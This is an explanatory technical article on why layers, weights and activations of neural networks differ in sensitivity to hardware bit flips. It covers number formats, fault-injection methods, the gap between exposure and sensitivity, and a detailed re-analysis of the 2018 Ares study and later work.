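# Why fault sensitivity differs between the layers and activations of a neural network

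## What a fault does to a number, and how an injection experiment works

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Some of the numbers it uses are learned in training and stay in memory for as long as the network runs, and others exist only while it processes one input. Hardware occasionally corrupts either kind. Engineers call the physical disturbance or defect that causes the error a fault, and they usually model it as one or more flipped bits (a 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse).

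Most flipped bits do no visible harm, but a few ruin the output. The effect depends on which bit flips, which number it belongs to and which part of the network holds that number. Protecting every part equally takes extra memory, time and energy, so researchers look for the parts that need protection most. They do this by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt chosen numbers, run the network and compare its output with that of a clean run. The fault sensitivity of a part is how much the output degrades when faults of a given kind occur there. A layer profile lists this measurement for each layer.

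### Weights, activations and layers

Networks consist of layers, and the main work of most layers is a matrix multiplication. A very small one looks like this:

$$XW=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.75&-0.75\end{pmatrix}=Y$$

The two rows of X are separate inputs, such as two images or two words of one sentence. The four numbers in W are the weights, or parameters. Their values were set during training, and the layer uses the same four for every input. The numbers in Y are activations, the values the layer computes for these particular inputs. Most networks apply a simple nonlinear function to Y before the next layer takes it as its own X. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so the −0.75 would become 0.

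A weight fault changes a stored weight, such as the 0.5 at the top left of W. Both numbers in the first column of Y then change, and so does the first output for every later input, until something reloads the weight. An activation fault changes a value after the layer has computed it, such as the 1.75 in Y. The rest of Y stays correct, and the error affects the results for only one input. It can still spread within those results, because in the next layer the bad value enters every sum in its row. An activation fault can also have no effect. If it turns −0.75 into −3, the ReLU outputs 0 either way.

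Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, arrange their weights in small filters, often three by three, which slide across the image and compute a weighted sum at every position using the same weights. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ares*, an early injection study, that a faulty filter weight is therefore used in the sum at every position, while a faulty input activation is used only in the few sums whose window covers it.

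Language models use a different design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each token becomes a vector of thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of similar blocks. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual block as an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. In the attention part, three weight matrices (the query, key and value projections) turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Each token then receives a mixture of tokens' values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps this mixture back into the main vector. The feed-forward part widens the vector (the up projection) and then narrows it again (the down projection). *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports that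 Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini widens the vector from 3,072 numbers to 16,384.

The block also normalizes vectors, rescaling each one by statistics computed from its own entries, so one enormous entry pushes all the others towards zero. Residual connections add the input of each part to its output, so a corrupted value can bypass every later part. After the last block, an output layer turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

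The model first processes all the prompt's tokens together, a stage called prefill, and produces the first new token. It then enters a decode loop, generating one token per pass and feeding each new token back in as input. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A fault in this cache has features of both kinds of fault. It corrupts activations, but these stay in memory for the whole answer, so the error can influence every later token.

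### Where faults come from, and what memory protection catches

Reagen and colleagues list the classical causes of hardware faults. Particles from cosmic rays strike memory cells. A circuit can finish too late when the supply voltage dips or when engineers lower it to save energy. Some cells are weak when manufactured, and others wear out. A particle strike causes a transient fault and leaves the device intact, whereas a weak cell keeps failing in the same place.

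In large data centres, defective chips now seem to matter more than cosmic rays. Meta (2025) estimates that radiation and similar disturbances cause about one fault per million devices, while faulty silicon causes about one silent miscomputation per thousand. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces such persistent or recurring errors to latent defects, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage and clock-frequency settings. These errors are still rare on any one processor. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ByteDance engineers and their co-authors report that a detector found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one incident roughly every eight days.

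*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical trouble or silent corruption caused 37 of the job's interruptions, or 5.5%, and the engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In one instance, 32 consecutive parameters in a single layer, out of two trillion in the model, jumped by more than ten million.

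Faults can also be deliberate. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can damage image classifiers this way on a graphics card with its memory protection switched off.

That protection is error-correcting memory, or ECC, which stores a few check bits alongside the data. GPUs usually have 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, according to *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026). The most common code corrects any single wrong bit in such a group and detects any two. Two wrong bits stop the program, so the error is noticed. With three or more, the code usually detects the error but occasionally changes the data to another wrong value. Multi-bit errors occur in practice. One defective driver circuit inside a memory chip can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits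 at once, and *RangeGuard* cites a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs that was interrupted 72 times by uncorrectable memory errors. Attackers can also cause multi-bit errors, as *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated on GPUs with ECC switched on.

The larger gap is that ECC protects only data already in memory. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores it with matching check bits, so ECC detects no error. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from a production cluster and found that standard ECC missed errors of this type. A checksum on the matrix multiplication itself can catch many of them. On a server GPU with ECC, a single flipped bit in a stored weight is mostly no longer a problem, but a wrong result from the arithmetic unit still is. A cheap embedded chip without ECC has both problems.

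### One flip in three number formats

The damage from a flip depends first of all on how the hardware writes numbers down. Floating-point formats resemble scientific notation. They have a sign bit *s*, an exponent field *e* and a fraction field *m*, and together these stand for

$$x=(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-\text{bias}}\times 1.m$$

The float16 format has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and a bias of 15. The bfloat16 format also takes 16 bits but has 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits and a bias of 127, which gives it a far wider range and less precision. Many deployed networks instead use 8-bit integers with a shared scale that converts each integer into a real value. With a scale of 1/128, the integer 64 represents 0.5.

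Here is what happens to 0.5 when the most damaging bit flips, and when the least important one does:

| Format | 0.5 as stored | After the worst flip | New value | Lowest bit flipped instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 | about 0.5005 |
| bfloat16 | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 0.5039 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | 01000000 | 11000000 | −0.5 | about 0.5078 |

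Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 in float16 changes the stored exponent from 14 to 30 and the value from 2⁻¹ to 2¹⁵. In bfloat16, the same flip changes the stored exponent from 126 to 254 and the value from 2⁻¹ to 2¹²⁷. A signed 8-bit integer with a scale of 1/128 has no exponent. Its top bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the value by 1.0, the largest change a single flip can cause in this format.

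Ko and colleagues derive a general rule for bfloat16 that also applies to the other floating-point formats. Flipping the sign bit changes a number by twice its magnitude, and flipping a fraction bit changes it by at most half its magnitude. Flipping exponent bit *p*, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2ᵖ. For the top exponent bit, this factor is 65,536 in float16 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16.

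Direction matters as well. A flip from 0 to 1 in the exponent enlarges the number, and a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it, which is much less dangerous: in float16, 4.0 falls to about 0.00006, an error of no more than 4. Trained weights are mostly well below 1 in size, and every number below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Turn that around and it explains a great deal of the experimental record. As long as the top exponent bit stays 0, the number stays below 2, whatever happens to the other fifteen bits. Only one flip in sixteen can throw a small weight out of its normal range, and that flip always enlarges it. (Numbers from 1 up to 2 fare worst. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into "not a number", a special code that contaminates every sum it enters.)

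With the corrupted float16 weight in the small matrix above, the first column of Y changes from 1 and 1.75 to about 32,768 and 98,304. The second value exceeds 65,504, the largest finite number float16 can hold, so it becomes infinity. With the corrupted 8-bit weight, the same column becomes 0 and −1.25, which are wrong but of ordinary size.

Measurements agree with the arithmetic. When Huang and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit of float16 activations in Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test fell to 62.8%. Flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80.4% or higher. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced a flip in a running program that changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. The program used 32-bit arithmetic, which has the same exponent width as bfloat16. Huang and colleagues also ranked the formats by how well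 a model recovers: quantized integers first, then float16, float32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 ranks below float32 because, although their exponents are equally wide, a random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit in bfloat16 and a 1 in 32 chance in float32.

Integer arithmetic is still vulnerable to large errors. Hardware that multiplies 8-bit integers usually adds the products in a 32-bit register, and a flip near the top of that register can shift the sum by a billion steps or more. The shared scale is also usually a floating-point number, so it has the same weakness as other floating-point numbers.

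### How researchers inject a fault

An injection experiment starts with a fault-free run, whose output serves as the reference. The researchers then pick a layer, a number in that layer and a bit in that number, usually at random. They flip the bit, run the network on the same input, record the result and restore the original value. They repeat this, often many thousands of times.

Faults are easy to inject into weights because the weights are known before the run begins. Reagen and colleagues altered the saved weights beforehand. Activations do not exist until the network computes them, so the injection has to happen during the run. Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use hooks, which are small functions that the software library PyTorch calls just before or just after a layer runs. With language models, the researchers also switch off random sampling, so that the model always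 takes the highest-scoring token. Otherwise two clean runs could differ, and nobody could tell which differences the fault had caused.

These experiments inject faults into the network's own numbers, at what Chai and colleagues call the algorithm level. This is fast, but it ignores the hardware that runs the network. They distinguish it from injecting faults into the individual instructions a GPU executes and from injecting them into a simulated chip, which is the most faithful method but can be orders of magnitude slower than real hardware. The choice of level limits which failures an experiment can find. For example, a GPU also computes memory addresses, and a bit flip in an address can crash the program, but an experiment that flips only weights and activations will never produce that crash.

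Injection experiments commonly use one of three scopes. The widest injects faults anywhere in the model, often in any of its weights, and shows how much corruption the network tolerates but not which parts are most sensitive. The second injects faults into one layer at a time, keeping the others clean, to produce a layer profile. The third corrupts only activations, which separates errors of computation from errors of storage. Reagen and colleagues applied all three to the same set of networks. In transformers, researchers often target a single component, such as the down projection, rather than a whole layer. Experiments rarely cover every operation. Sun and colleagues, for example, inject only into the large matrix multiplications inside the blocks, reasoning that these account for 94% of the computation in a typical 7-billion-parameter model.

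### Two ways to set the dose

Some researchers fix a bit error rate (BER), the probability that any one bit in the targeted part flips. Others run many single-fault trials, injecting exactly one fault in each. The two methods measure different things, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from treating their results as equivalent.

Let a part hold *N* bits, let *b* be the bit error rate, and let *p* be the probability that one random flip in that part ruins the output. The expected number of flips is *bN*. If the flips act independently, then

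$$P(\text{failure})\approx 1-e^{-bNp}$$

A single-fault trial estimates *p*, whereas an experiment at a fixed bit error rate measures the product *Np*, which combines the part's size with its fragility. If two layers have equally dangerous individual bits, but one has a thousand weights and the other a hundred thousand, the larger layer will fail at an error rate a hundred times lower and look a hundred times more fragile in the profile.

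Results from Ko and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. They flipped only the top exponent bit of bfloat16 values in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, which gave about 1.5 flips per run, accuracy fell to near guessing in 10 of 100 runs. At 10⁻¹², which gave 0.15 flips per run on average, this happened in 1 of 100. Both results imply that about 7% of such flips are fatal. The formula evidently has the right form, though the close agreement is partly luck, since the single failure at the lower rate could easily have been zero or three.

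Ko and colleagues found that two language models lost accuracy at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than ResNet-50, an image classifier. They suggest that attention and residual connections are the likely reason. They may be right, but part of the gap comes from model size. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and the smaller of the two language models has about a billion, so at the same error rate the language model gets about forty times as many bit flips in its weights alone.

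Average results can hide rare, severe failures, whether an experiment injects a single fault per trial or flips bits at a fixed rate. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random flips at a fixed rate in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, left most of 500 runs close to normal, but 26 collapsed. Replaying the flips from some of the collapsed runs one by one revealed single bits that could cause the damage alone. Single-fault trials can miss such bits because they test only a small fraction of the possible faults. A thousand trials without a failure are still consistent with a true failure probability of about 0.3%, which in a model with a billion 16-bit weights would mean 48 million bits that cause failure when flipped.

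A single flipped bit is not a realistic fault in memory with ECC, because the hardware repairs it. Sun and colleagues therefore flip two bits whenever they corrupt a weight. Huang and colleagues flip one bit by default, arguing that some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full protection and that one flip is the smallest disturbance worth studying. When they flipped two bits in the same weight instead, average accuracy over 13 tests fell modestly, from 64.0% to 61.9%.

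An experiment that flips one uniformly chosen bit imitates a particle strike or a weak memory cell fairly well, but it is a poor model of a worn arithmetic unit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated permanent defects in the logic of a data-centre GPU and catalogued the wrong values that came out. About half were zeros. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one flipped, and the exponent bits were the least affected. Infinities and "not a number" codes made up about 1% of all corrupted values. Single-bit experiments therefore probably overstate how often a worn unit produces an extremely large number.

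### What counts as a failure

Each run ends in one of a few ways. A fault is masked if the final output stays correct or unchanged. It causes silent data corruption if the output is wrong and nothing warns the user. In other runs, the failure is detected because the program crashes or the hardware reports an error it cannot repair. Some researchers add a class for hangs, which Tung and colleagues define as runs that take more than twice their normal time.

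Studies differ in what they count as a wrong output. Chai and colleagues count any change in any output token as silent corruption. Sun and colleagues, who use multiple-choice and mathematics questions, check only whether the final answer is correct. If a flip makes a model write "roughly" instead of "about" but the model still reaches the right answer, the fault counts as corruption under the first definition and as masked under the second. Failure rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Many studies skip this classification and report accuracy with and without faults, so questions the model gets wrong anyway do not count against the fault.

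### Separating exposure from sensitivity

Someone who runs a network wants to know how many failures each part will cause over a month or a year. Sensitivity is only one factor in that:

**failures from a part = fault rate per bit × bits held × time held × probability of failure given one flip there**

The first three factors describe the hardware and how the network occupies it. The number of bits and the time they stay in place make up the part's exposure. The last factor is the part's sensitivity, the *p* of the single-fault trial. Chip designers have long used this kind of calculation. *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022) gives the rate of silent corruption from a memory cell as its raw fault rate times a timing factor times a vulnerability factor. *PVF* (2024) applies the vulnerability factor to neural networks as the "parameter vulnerability factor", the probability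 that a corrupted parameter leads to a wrong output. Meta proposes using such measurements to place sensitive layers on well-protected hardware and less sensitive layers on unprotected hardware.

Exposure to faults can easily matter more than sensitivity to them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) reports that the time between uncorrectable memory errors was 3.2 times shorter on NVIDIA's H100 than on the older A100, but only 24% shorter per gigabyte of memory. Most of the difference came from the H100 having more memory.

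The same holds inside a network. For example, a feed-forward matrix of 50 million 16-bit weights might stay in memory all day, with one flip in a thousand spoiling an answer. A vector of 4,096 activations might occupy its registers a tenth of the time, with one flip in twenty spoiling an answer. The activations are fifty times more sensitive per flip, but at the same fault rate per bit, the weights cause about 2,400 times as many failures. The fault rate is seldom the same, however. If ECC lets through only one weight flip in 100,000 and the registers have no protection, the activations cause about forty times as many failures.

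## Ares, 2018: the same networks injected as a whole, layer by layer, and in their activations

Ares is a fault-injection tool that Reagen and colleagues built at Harvard in 2018 for what they describe as the first large-scale empirical study of how neural networks respond to hardware faults. They tested the same six networks with faults injected into all the weights at once, into the weights of one layer at a time, and into the activations alone.

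The Ares researchers wanted to save energy and chip area. Conventional computers need error rates of around 10⁻¹⁵, which requires generous voltage margins and error correction. If a network works just as well with far more errors, designers can run its memory at a lower voltage or build it from denser, less reliable cells. The researchers therefore looked for the highest bit error rate at which they measured no increase in a network's classification error.

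| Network | Task | Error without faults | Weights | Activations per input | Weight format | Activation format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNetFC | handwritten digits | 1.68% | 270,000 | 410 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| LeNetCNN | handwritten digits | 0.9% | 600,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| CF-VGG | small photographs, 10 classes | 10.17% | 7.9 million | 250,000 | 2.10 | 3.12 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 35% | 135 million | 15 million | 2.10 | 13.4 |
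| ResNet50 | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 31% | 25 million | 10 million | 3.13 | 7.6 |
| TiGRU | spoken digits | 3.6% | 10 million | 200,000 | 2.12 | 4.4 |

LeNetFC consists only of fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. The two VGG networks have convolution layers followed by fully connected layers, and ResNet50 is almost entirely convolutional. TiGRU begins with a gated recurrent unit, a layer that processes a recording one time step at a time and passes a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next.

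All six networks store their numbers in fixed point, as integers scaled by a power of two. A format of 2.6 has two bits before the binary point, including the sign, and six after it, so it covers values from −2 to just under 2. The formats in the table are the narrowest each network can use without losing accuracy.

### Flips before the run and flips during it

For each experiment, the researchers choose a part of the network and a bit error rate, and Ares generates a uniformly random pattern of bit flips. Flipping bits in the saved weights, called static injection, adds no running time. Activations and hidden states need dynamic injection, in which Ares adds operations to the running network that flip bits in a layer's outputs or, in TiGRU, in the hidden state between time steps. Dynamic injection slowed the networks by a factor of at most 3.5, whereas older tools that track a program's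 individual instructions could slow it by a factor of 488.

The speed matters because a sweep covers fault rates across many powers of ten and repeats each rate with fresh fault patterns. In the layer-by-layer experiment on LeNetFC, the researchers drew 150 patterns at every rate. A handful would not have been enough, because a minority of patterns can cause much of the error. With 100 patterns at a rate of 10⁻³, LeNetCNN's average error was 12.2%, but its median error was only 6.8%. In the worst cases, the network tended to misclassify about half the digits consistently.

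The researchers also compared Ares with a real neural-network accelerator chip, on which they could lower the voltage of the weight memory until bits began to fail. The chip ran a three-layer, fully connected network on handwritten digits while on-chip counters recorded the error rate. Ares simulated the same network with uniformly random flips at the same average rates, and the two error curves differed by 12% on average. This is good evidence that Ares is accurate for one small network with faults in its weights, but the comparison did not cover convolution layers, activations or hidden states.

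Uniformly random flips model the errors of low-voltage memory fairly well, except in chips whose errors line up in columns. In the experiments for *EDEN* (2019), a system for running networks on DRAM at reduced voltage and with shortened timing, the uniform model fitted the errors of memory modules from three manufacturers better than three alternatives did. But *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) shows measurements from a chip with column-aligned errors. If the numbers are aligned in memory, one bad column can corrupt the top bit of many of them at once. Errors aligned in this way caused the earliest and steepest loss of accuracy in the *EDEN* experiments, so a uniform model can be too optimistic for such chips.

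### What whole networks tolerate, and how the number format changes it

With faults spread over all the weights, the six networks behaved in much the same way. Error stayed at its normal level up to some fault rate, rose slowly over a wide range of higher rates, and then climbed steeply. The networks differed in the rate at which error began to rise. Reagen and colleagues first stored all of them in a common 16-bit format, 3.13, the narrowest that suited every network. In that format, the highest harmless fault rate ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN.

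Five of the six networks can use a narrower format, and each of the five tolerated more errors in it. LeNetFC gained the most, with a tenfold higher harmless rate in format 2.6. The researchers attribute the gain to the format's range. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by 4 in format 3.13 and by 2 in format 2.6. Trained weights lie close to zero, so the wider range allows larger errors without improving accuracy. The extra fraction bits matter much less because flipping them changes a weight only slightly.

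Later experiments support this explanation. Stutz and colleagues kept the width fixed at 8 bits and changed only the range, in a network that classifies small photographs. When 0.05% of the weight bits flipped, the network's error rate rose from below 5% to 86% if all layers shared one range, but only to 5.5% if each layer had a range fitted to its own weights.

In *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance* (2020), Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues retested the six network designs with a new version of Ares, changing only how the sign was stored. In two's complement, the usual encoding, flipping the sign bit of a weight of 0.02 in a format with two integer bits gives −1.98. In sign-magnitude encoding, the same flip gives −0.02. The switch raised the tolerable error rate by up to ten times at the same width, almost as much as if the sign bit never failed. The sign bit therefore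 accounts for much of the fragility that the original study measured.

The same idea can guide memory design. In a companion study, *On-Chip Deep Neural Network Storage with Multi-Level eNVM*, Donato, Reagen and colleagues (2018) simulated memory cells that each hold several bits, which saves space but causes more misreadings. They could store LeNetCNN's low bits densely with almost no loss of accuracy, but storing the top bits in the densest cells raised the error from 0.85% to as much as 6.3%.

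*MaxNVM* (Pentecost, Donato and colleagues, 2019) found that compressed weights are more vulnerable than ordinary ones, even though they use fewer bits. One of its formats stores only the nonzero weights, plus a mask with one bit per position that marks where they belong. A flip in the mask can shift the weights that follow it into the wrong places, which is far worse than a small error in one weight. The advantage of narrow formats in the Ares results applies to plain fixed-point numbers.

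### One layer at a time

To profile each layer, the researchers injected faults into its weights and kept all the other layers clean. In the deeper networks, they grouped similar neighbouring layers into layer blocks. The largest difference within a network was in CF-VGG, where the harmless rate of the first fully connected layer (FC-1) was 2,781 times that of the fourth layer block (LB-4). Across all six networks, harmless rates spanned about five orders of magnitude, from LB-4 of VGG16, the most fragile, to FC-1 of CF-VGG, the most tolerant.

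As the fault rate rose, accuracy fell gradually when the faults were in fully connected or recurrent layers, and more abruptly when they were in convolution layers. The range of fault rates between the first measurable harm and a 10% increase in error was widest for VGG16's blocks and narrowest for ResNet50's. A designer who accepts a small loss of accuracy can therefore raise the fault rate considerably in VGG16, but ResNet50 needs a wider safety margin.

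It is well established that layers differ in fault sensitivity. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) also found a different harmless rate for each of three layers in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and attributed the harm to flips from 0 to 1 in the top bits of small weights. The exact size of a difference is less certain, because Reagen and colleagues profiled only one trained copy of each network. Pyne and colleagues trained 20 copies of CF-VGG's design with identical settings and different random starting points. The fault rate at which error first rose by 0.5% over each copy's own baseline varied up to fourfold. Measured against a common baseline, it varied up to sixteenfold, partly because more accurate copies had to lose more accuracy to reach the threshold. For a 10% rise over that common baseline, the copies' fault rates were within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

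Chance in training could thus explain a threefold difference between two layers in the Ares profiles, but almost certainly not a 2,781-fold one. Bolchini and colleagues similarly report, in *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models*, that different implementations of ResNet20, another image classifier, produced different resilience figures even though they were trained on the same images.

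### Converting rates into numbers of flips

All these comparisons use bit error rates. Such rates suit memory designers because the voltage sets them, but they do not separate a network's size from its fragility. Multiplying the rate by the number of exposed bits gives the expected number of flips. Stutz and colleagues state this relation explicitly, but Reagen and colleagues do not apply it to their results, so the flip counts below are calculated from the totals and harmless error rates in the Ares paper.

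| Injected part | Bits exposed | Highest harmless rate | Expected flips at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, weights | 2.16 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 9 |
| LeNetCNN, weights | 9.6 million | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | about 58 |
| VGG16, activations | 255 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ or lower | at most 51 |
| ResNet50, activations | 130 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ or lower | at most 26 |
| LeNetCNN, activations | 405,000 | 10⁻⁵ or higher | at least 4 |
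| LeNetFC, activations | 3,280 | 10⁻⁵ or higher | at least 0.03 |

VGG16's weights appear 1,500 times as fragile as LeNetCNN's when measured by the rate of flips, but only about seven times as fragile when measured by their number, because VGG16 has 225 times as many weights. Even the factor of seven is somewhat uncertain, since copies of one network can differ by a factor of four. VGG16's harmless rate produces about nine flips per run, and only one flip in sixteen hits a top bit, so fewer than half of the runs contain a top-bit flip.

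The same correction applies to layers, as the error curve for the last layer of LeNetFC illustrates. That layer has only a thousand weights, and its curve rises in steps, which Ares attributes to the fault rate becoming high enough to flip one more bit on average.

The paper's weight totals for CF-VGG limit how much of the 2,781-fold difference size can explain. The network has 7.6 million convolution weights and 270,000 fully connected ones. If LB-4 held every convolution weight and FC-1 held nearly every fully connected one, LB-4 would be about 28 times as large as FC-1.

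The assumption about FC-1 is probably right. Pentecost and colleagues give 7,899,840 weights for a 12-layer VGG network trained on the same images, which is exactly the total for ten convolution layers of the usual VGG widths, a fully connected layer of 512 by 512 and an output layer of 512 by 10. Size therefore explains a factor of 28 at most, so a random flip in LB-4 is still more dangerous than one in FC-1, but by roughly two orders of magnitude instead of three and a half.

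In VGG16, correcting for the number of weights has the opposite effect. The first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights, while all the convolution layers together have 15 million. At any given fault rate, that layer receives at least seven times as many flips as LB-4, yet LB-4 fails first. A flip in LB-4 must therefore be at least seven times as harmful as one in the fully connected layer.

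Confusing a layer's size with its fragility may also explain some contradictory results. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) gave every bit the same chance of flipping and found that faults in fully connected layers did more damage than faults in convolution layers, apparently the reverse of the CF-VGG result. In designs like VGG16, fully connected layers hold almost 90% of the weights, so they receive a similar share of the flips when every bit is equally likely to flip.

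If a whole layer must go into one kind of memory, its harmless rate shows directly whether that memory is good enough. The danger of a single flip is a better guide to where to put a limited number of check bits, because larger layers also need more bits to protect them. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), whose co-author Paul Whatmough also worked on Ares, took the second approach and measured accuracy given that a transient error had already occurred.

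Much of the later work on estimating failure rates also injects single bit flips. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, count Ares among the standard software tools but point out that uniform sampling wastes effort, because flipping the same bit position can be harmless in one number and very damaging in another. They grouped numbers by value before choosing where to inject, which let them use up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier statistical method.

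### Activations against weights, and the reuse argument

When Reagen and colleagues injected faults only into activations and hidden states, most of the networks tolerated fault rates at least as high as they did in weights. The difference was largest in the two ImageNet networks, where activations tolerated up to 50 times the rate that weights did. That figure matches VGG16, which tolerated a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ in its weights and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in its activations.

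Part of this gap also arises because VGG16 has 8.5 times as many weight bits as activation bits. In numbers of flips, the factor of 50 shrinks to about 6 (51 in the activations against 9 in the weights). In LeNetCNN, the weights may even tolerate more flips than the activations. The weights tolerated about 58, and the activations would have to withstand a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to match that. Ares reports only that their harmless rate is 10⁻⁵ or more. In LeNetFC, a rate of 10⁻⁵ corrupts only about one activation per thirty inputs, so a harmless result there is mostly due to inputs that had no fault.

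Reagen and colleagues suggest that activations tolerate faults better than weights because the network reuses each filter weight across the whole image. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it separately. The standard layout of VGG16 allows a rough check, which is not in the paper. The table gives the number of outputs in the same layer that one faulty weight or one faulty activation can reach. VGG16 arranges its convolution layers in five groups and halves the width and height of the image after each group.

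| Part of VGG16 | Weights | Outputs reached by one weight | Outputs reached by one activation | Weights × outputs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 39,000 | 50,176 | 576 | 1.9 billion |
| Group 2 | 221,000 | 12,544 | 1,152 | 2.8 billion |
| Group 3 | 1.5 million | 3,136 | 2,304 | 4.6 billion |
| Group 4 | 5.9 million | 784 | 4,608 | 4.6 billion |
| Group 5 | 7.1 million | 196 | 4,608 | 1.4 billion |
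| First fully connected layer | 103 million | 1 | 4,096 | 0.1 billion |

The reuse argument clearly holds in the early groups, where a faulty weight affects up to 87 times as many outputs as a faulty activation. It fails from group 4 onwards, because the image has shrunk and the layer has 512 filters, each of which uses the faulty activation in up to nine sums. In a fully connected layer, a weight affects one output, while an activation affects all of them. (Transformers also reuse their weights, once for every token.) Reuse can therefore explain why weights are more fragile than activations near the input of a convolutional network, but it cannot explain such a difference throughout the network.

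Reuse explains the layer profiles better. If the danger of a flipped weight is proportional to the number of outputs it reaches, a group's sensitivity at a given error rate should follow the number of multiplications it performs, shown in the last column. This predicts that groups 3 and 4 are the most sensitive and the fully connected layer by far the least, which agrees with the measurements if LB-4 is group 4, as its name suggests. CF-VGG has the same filter widths up to its fourth group. If it also halves its images after each group, groups 3 and 4 should again be the most sensitive, and the fourth group should exceed FC-1 by a factor of 360. This accounts for a large part of the measured factor of 2,781, though not all of it.

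Two matches are weak support for this crude rule, which ignores the size of each layer's weights and what later layers do with the error. The rule does suggest that the ranking depends on the unit used to compare layers. Per flip, weights in the earliest layers should be the most dangerous, because they affect the most outputs. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern, with lower convolution layers more fragile than higher ones when their weights are disturbed.

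The claim that activations tolerate faults better than weights does not always hold. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) tested an 8-bit network whose weights had been confined to a narrow range during training, which forces the network to base its decisions on more of them. Flipping 0.1% of the weight bits raised its error from 5.0% to 5.4%, while flipping 0.1% of the activation bits raised it from 5.2% to 7.4%.

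*EDEN* reports the same reversal in ResNet101, a deeper relative of ResNet50, where weights usually tolerated more errors than activations. Unlike the Ares study, *EDEN* helped its networks tolerate errors by retraining them with gradually increasing error rates and replacing any implausibly large number with zero. In eight networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, replacing these numbers with zero raised the tolerable error rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³.

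Other results from Ares also changed. VGG16, the most fragile of the six networks in 2018, now tolerated errors in 5% of its bits, ten times the rate tolerated by the much smaller SqueezeNet. The first and last convolution layers tolerated error rates only two to three times lower than the average layer between them.

The number of flips probably explains much of this change. In the Ares experiments, a few flips could cause harm and a single huge error could spoil a run, so a network with more bits had more chances to fail. At a rate of 5%, VGG16 has over 200 million flipped weight bits. With the extreme values removed, the outcome depends on the share of numbers that are wrong, and a large network has more correct numbers to average out the errors.

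## Single flips in the weights of image classifiers: average damage and worst-case damage

The Ares networks stored their weights in fixed point, where even the worst flip changes a weight by only a few units. A year later, in *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format at the time. They flipped one bit per run to find out how much harm the worst bit of each weight can do, because an attacker may be able to choose the bit. Many classifiers now run on 8-bit integers, so the paper's main figures are partly out of date, but most of its explanations still hold.

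### Testing weights one bit at a time

Hong and colleagues tested 19 networks, from small ones for handwritten digits to five well-known ImageNet classifiers. After each flip they computed

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

A parameter counted as vulnerable if flipping a single one of its 32 bits could reduce the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. For LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 98.8% accuracy, that means falling below 88.9%.

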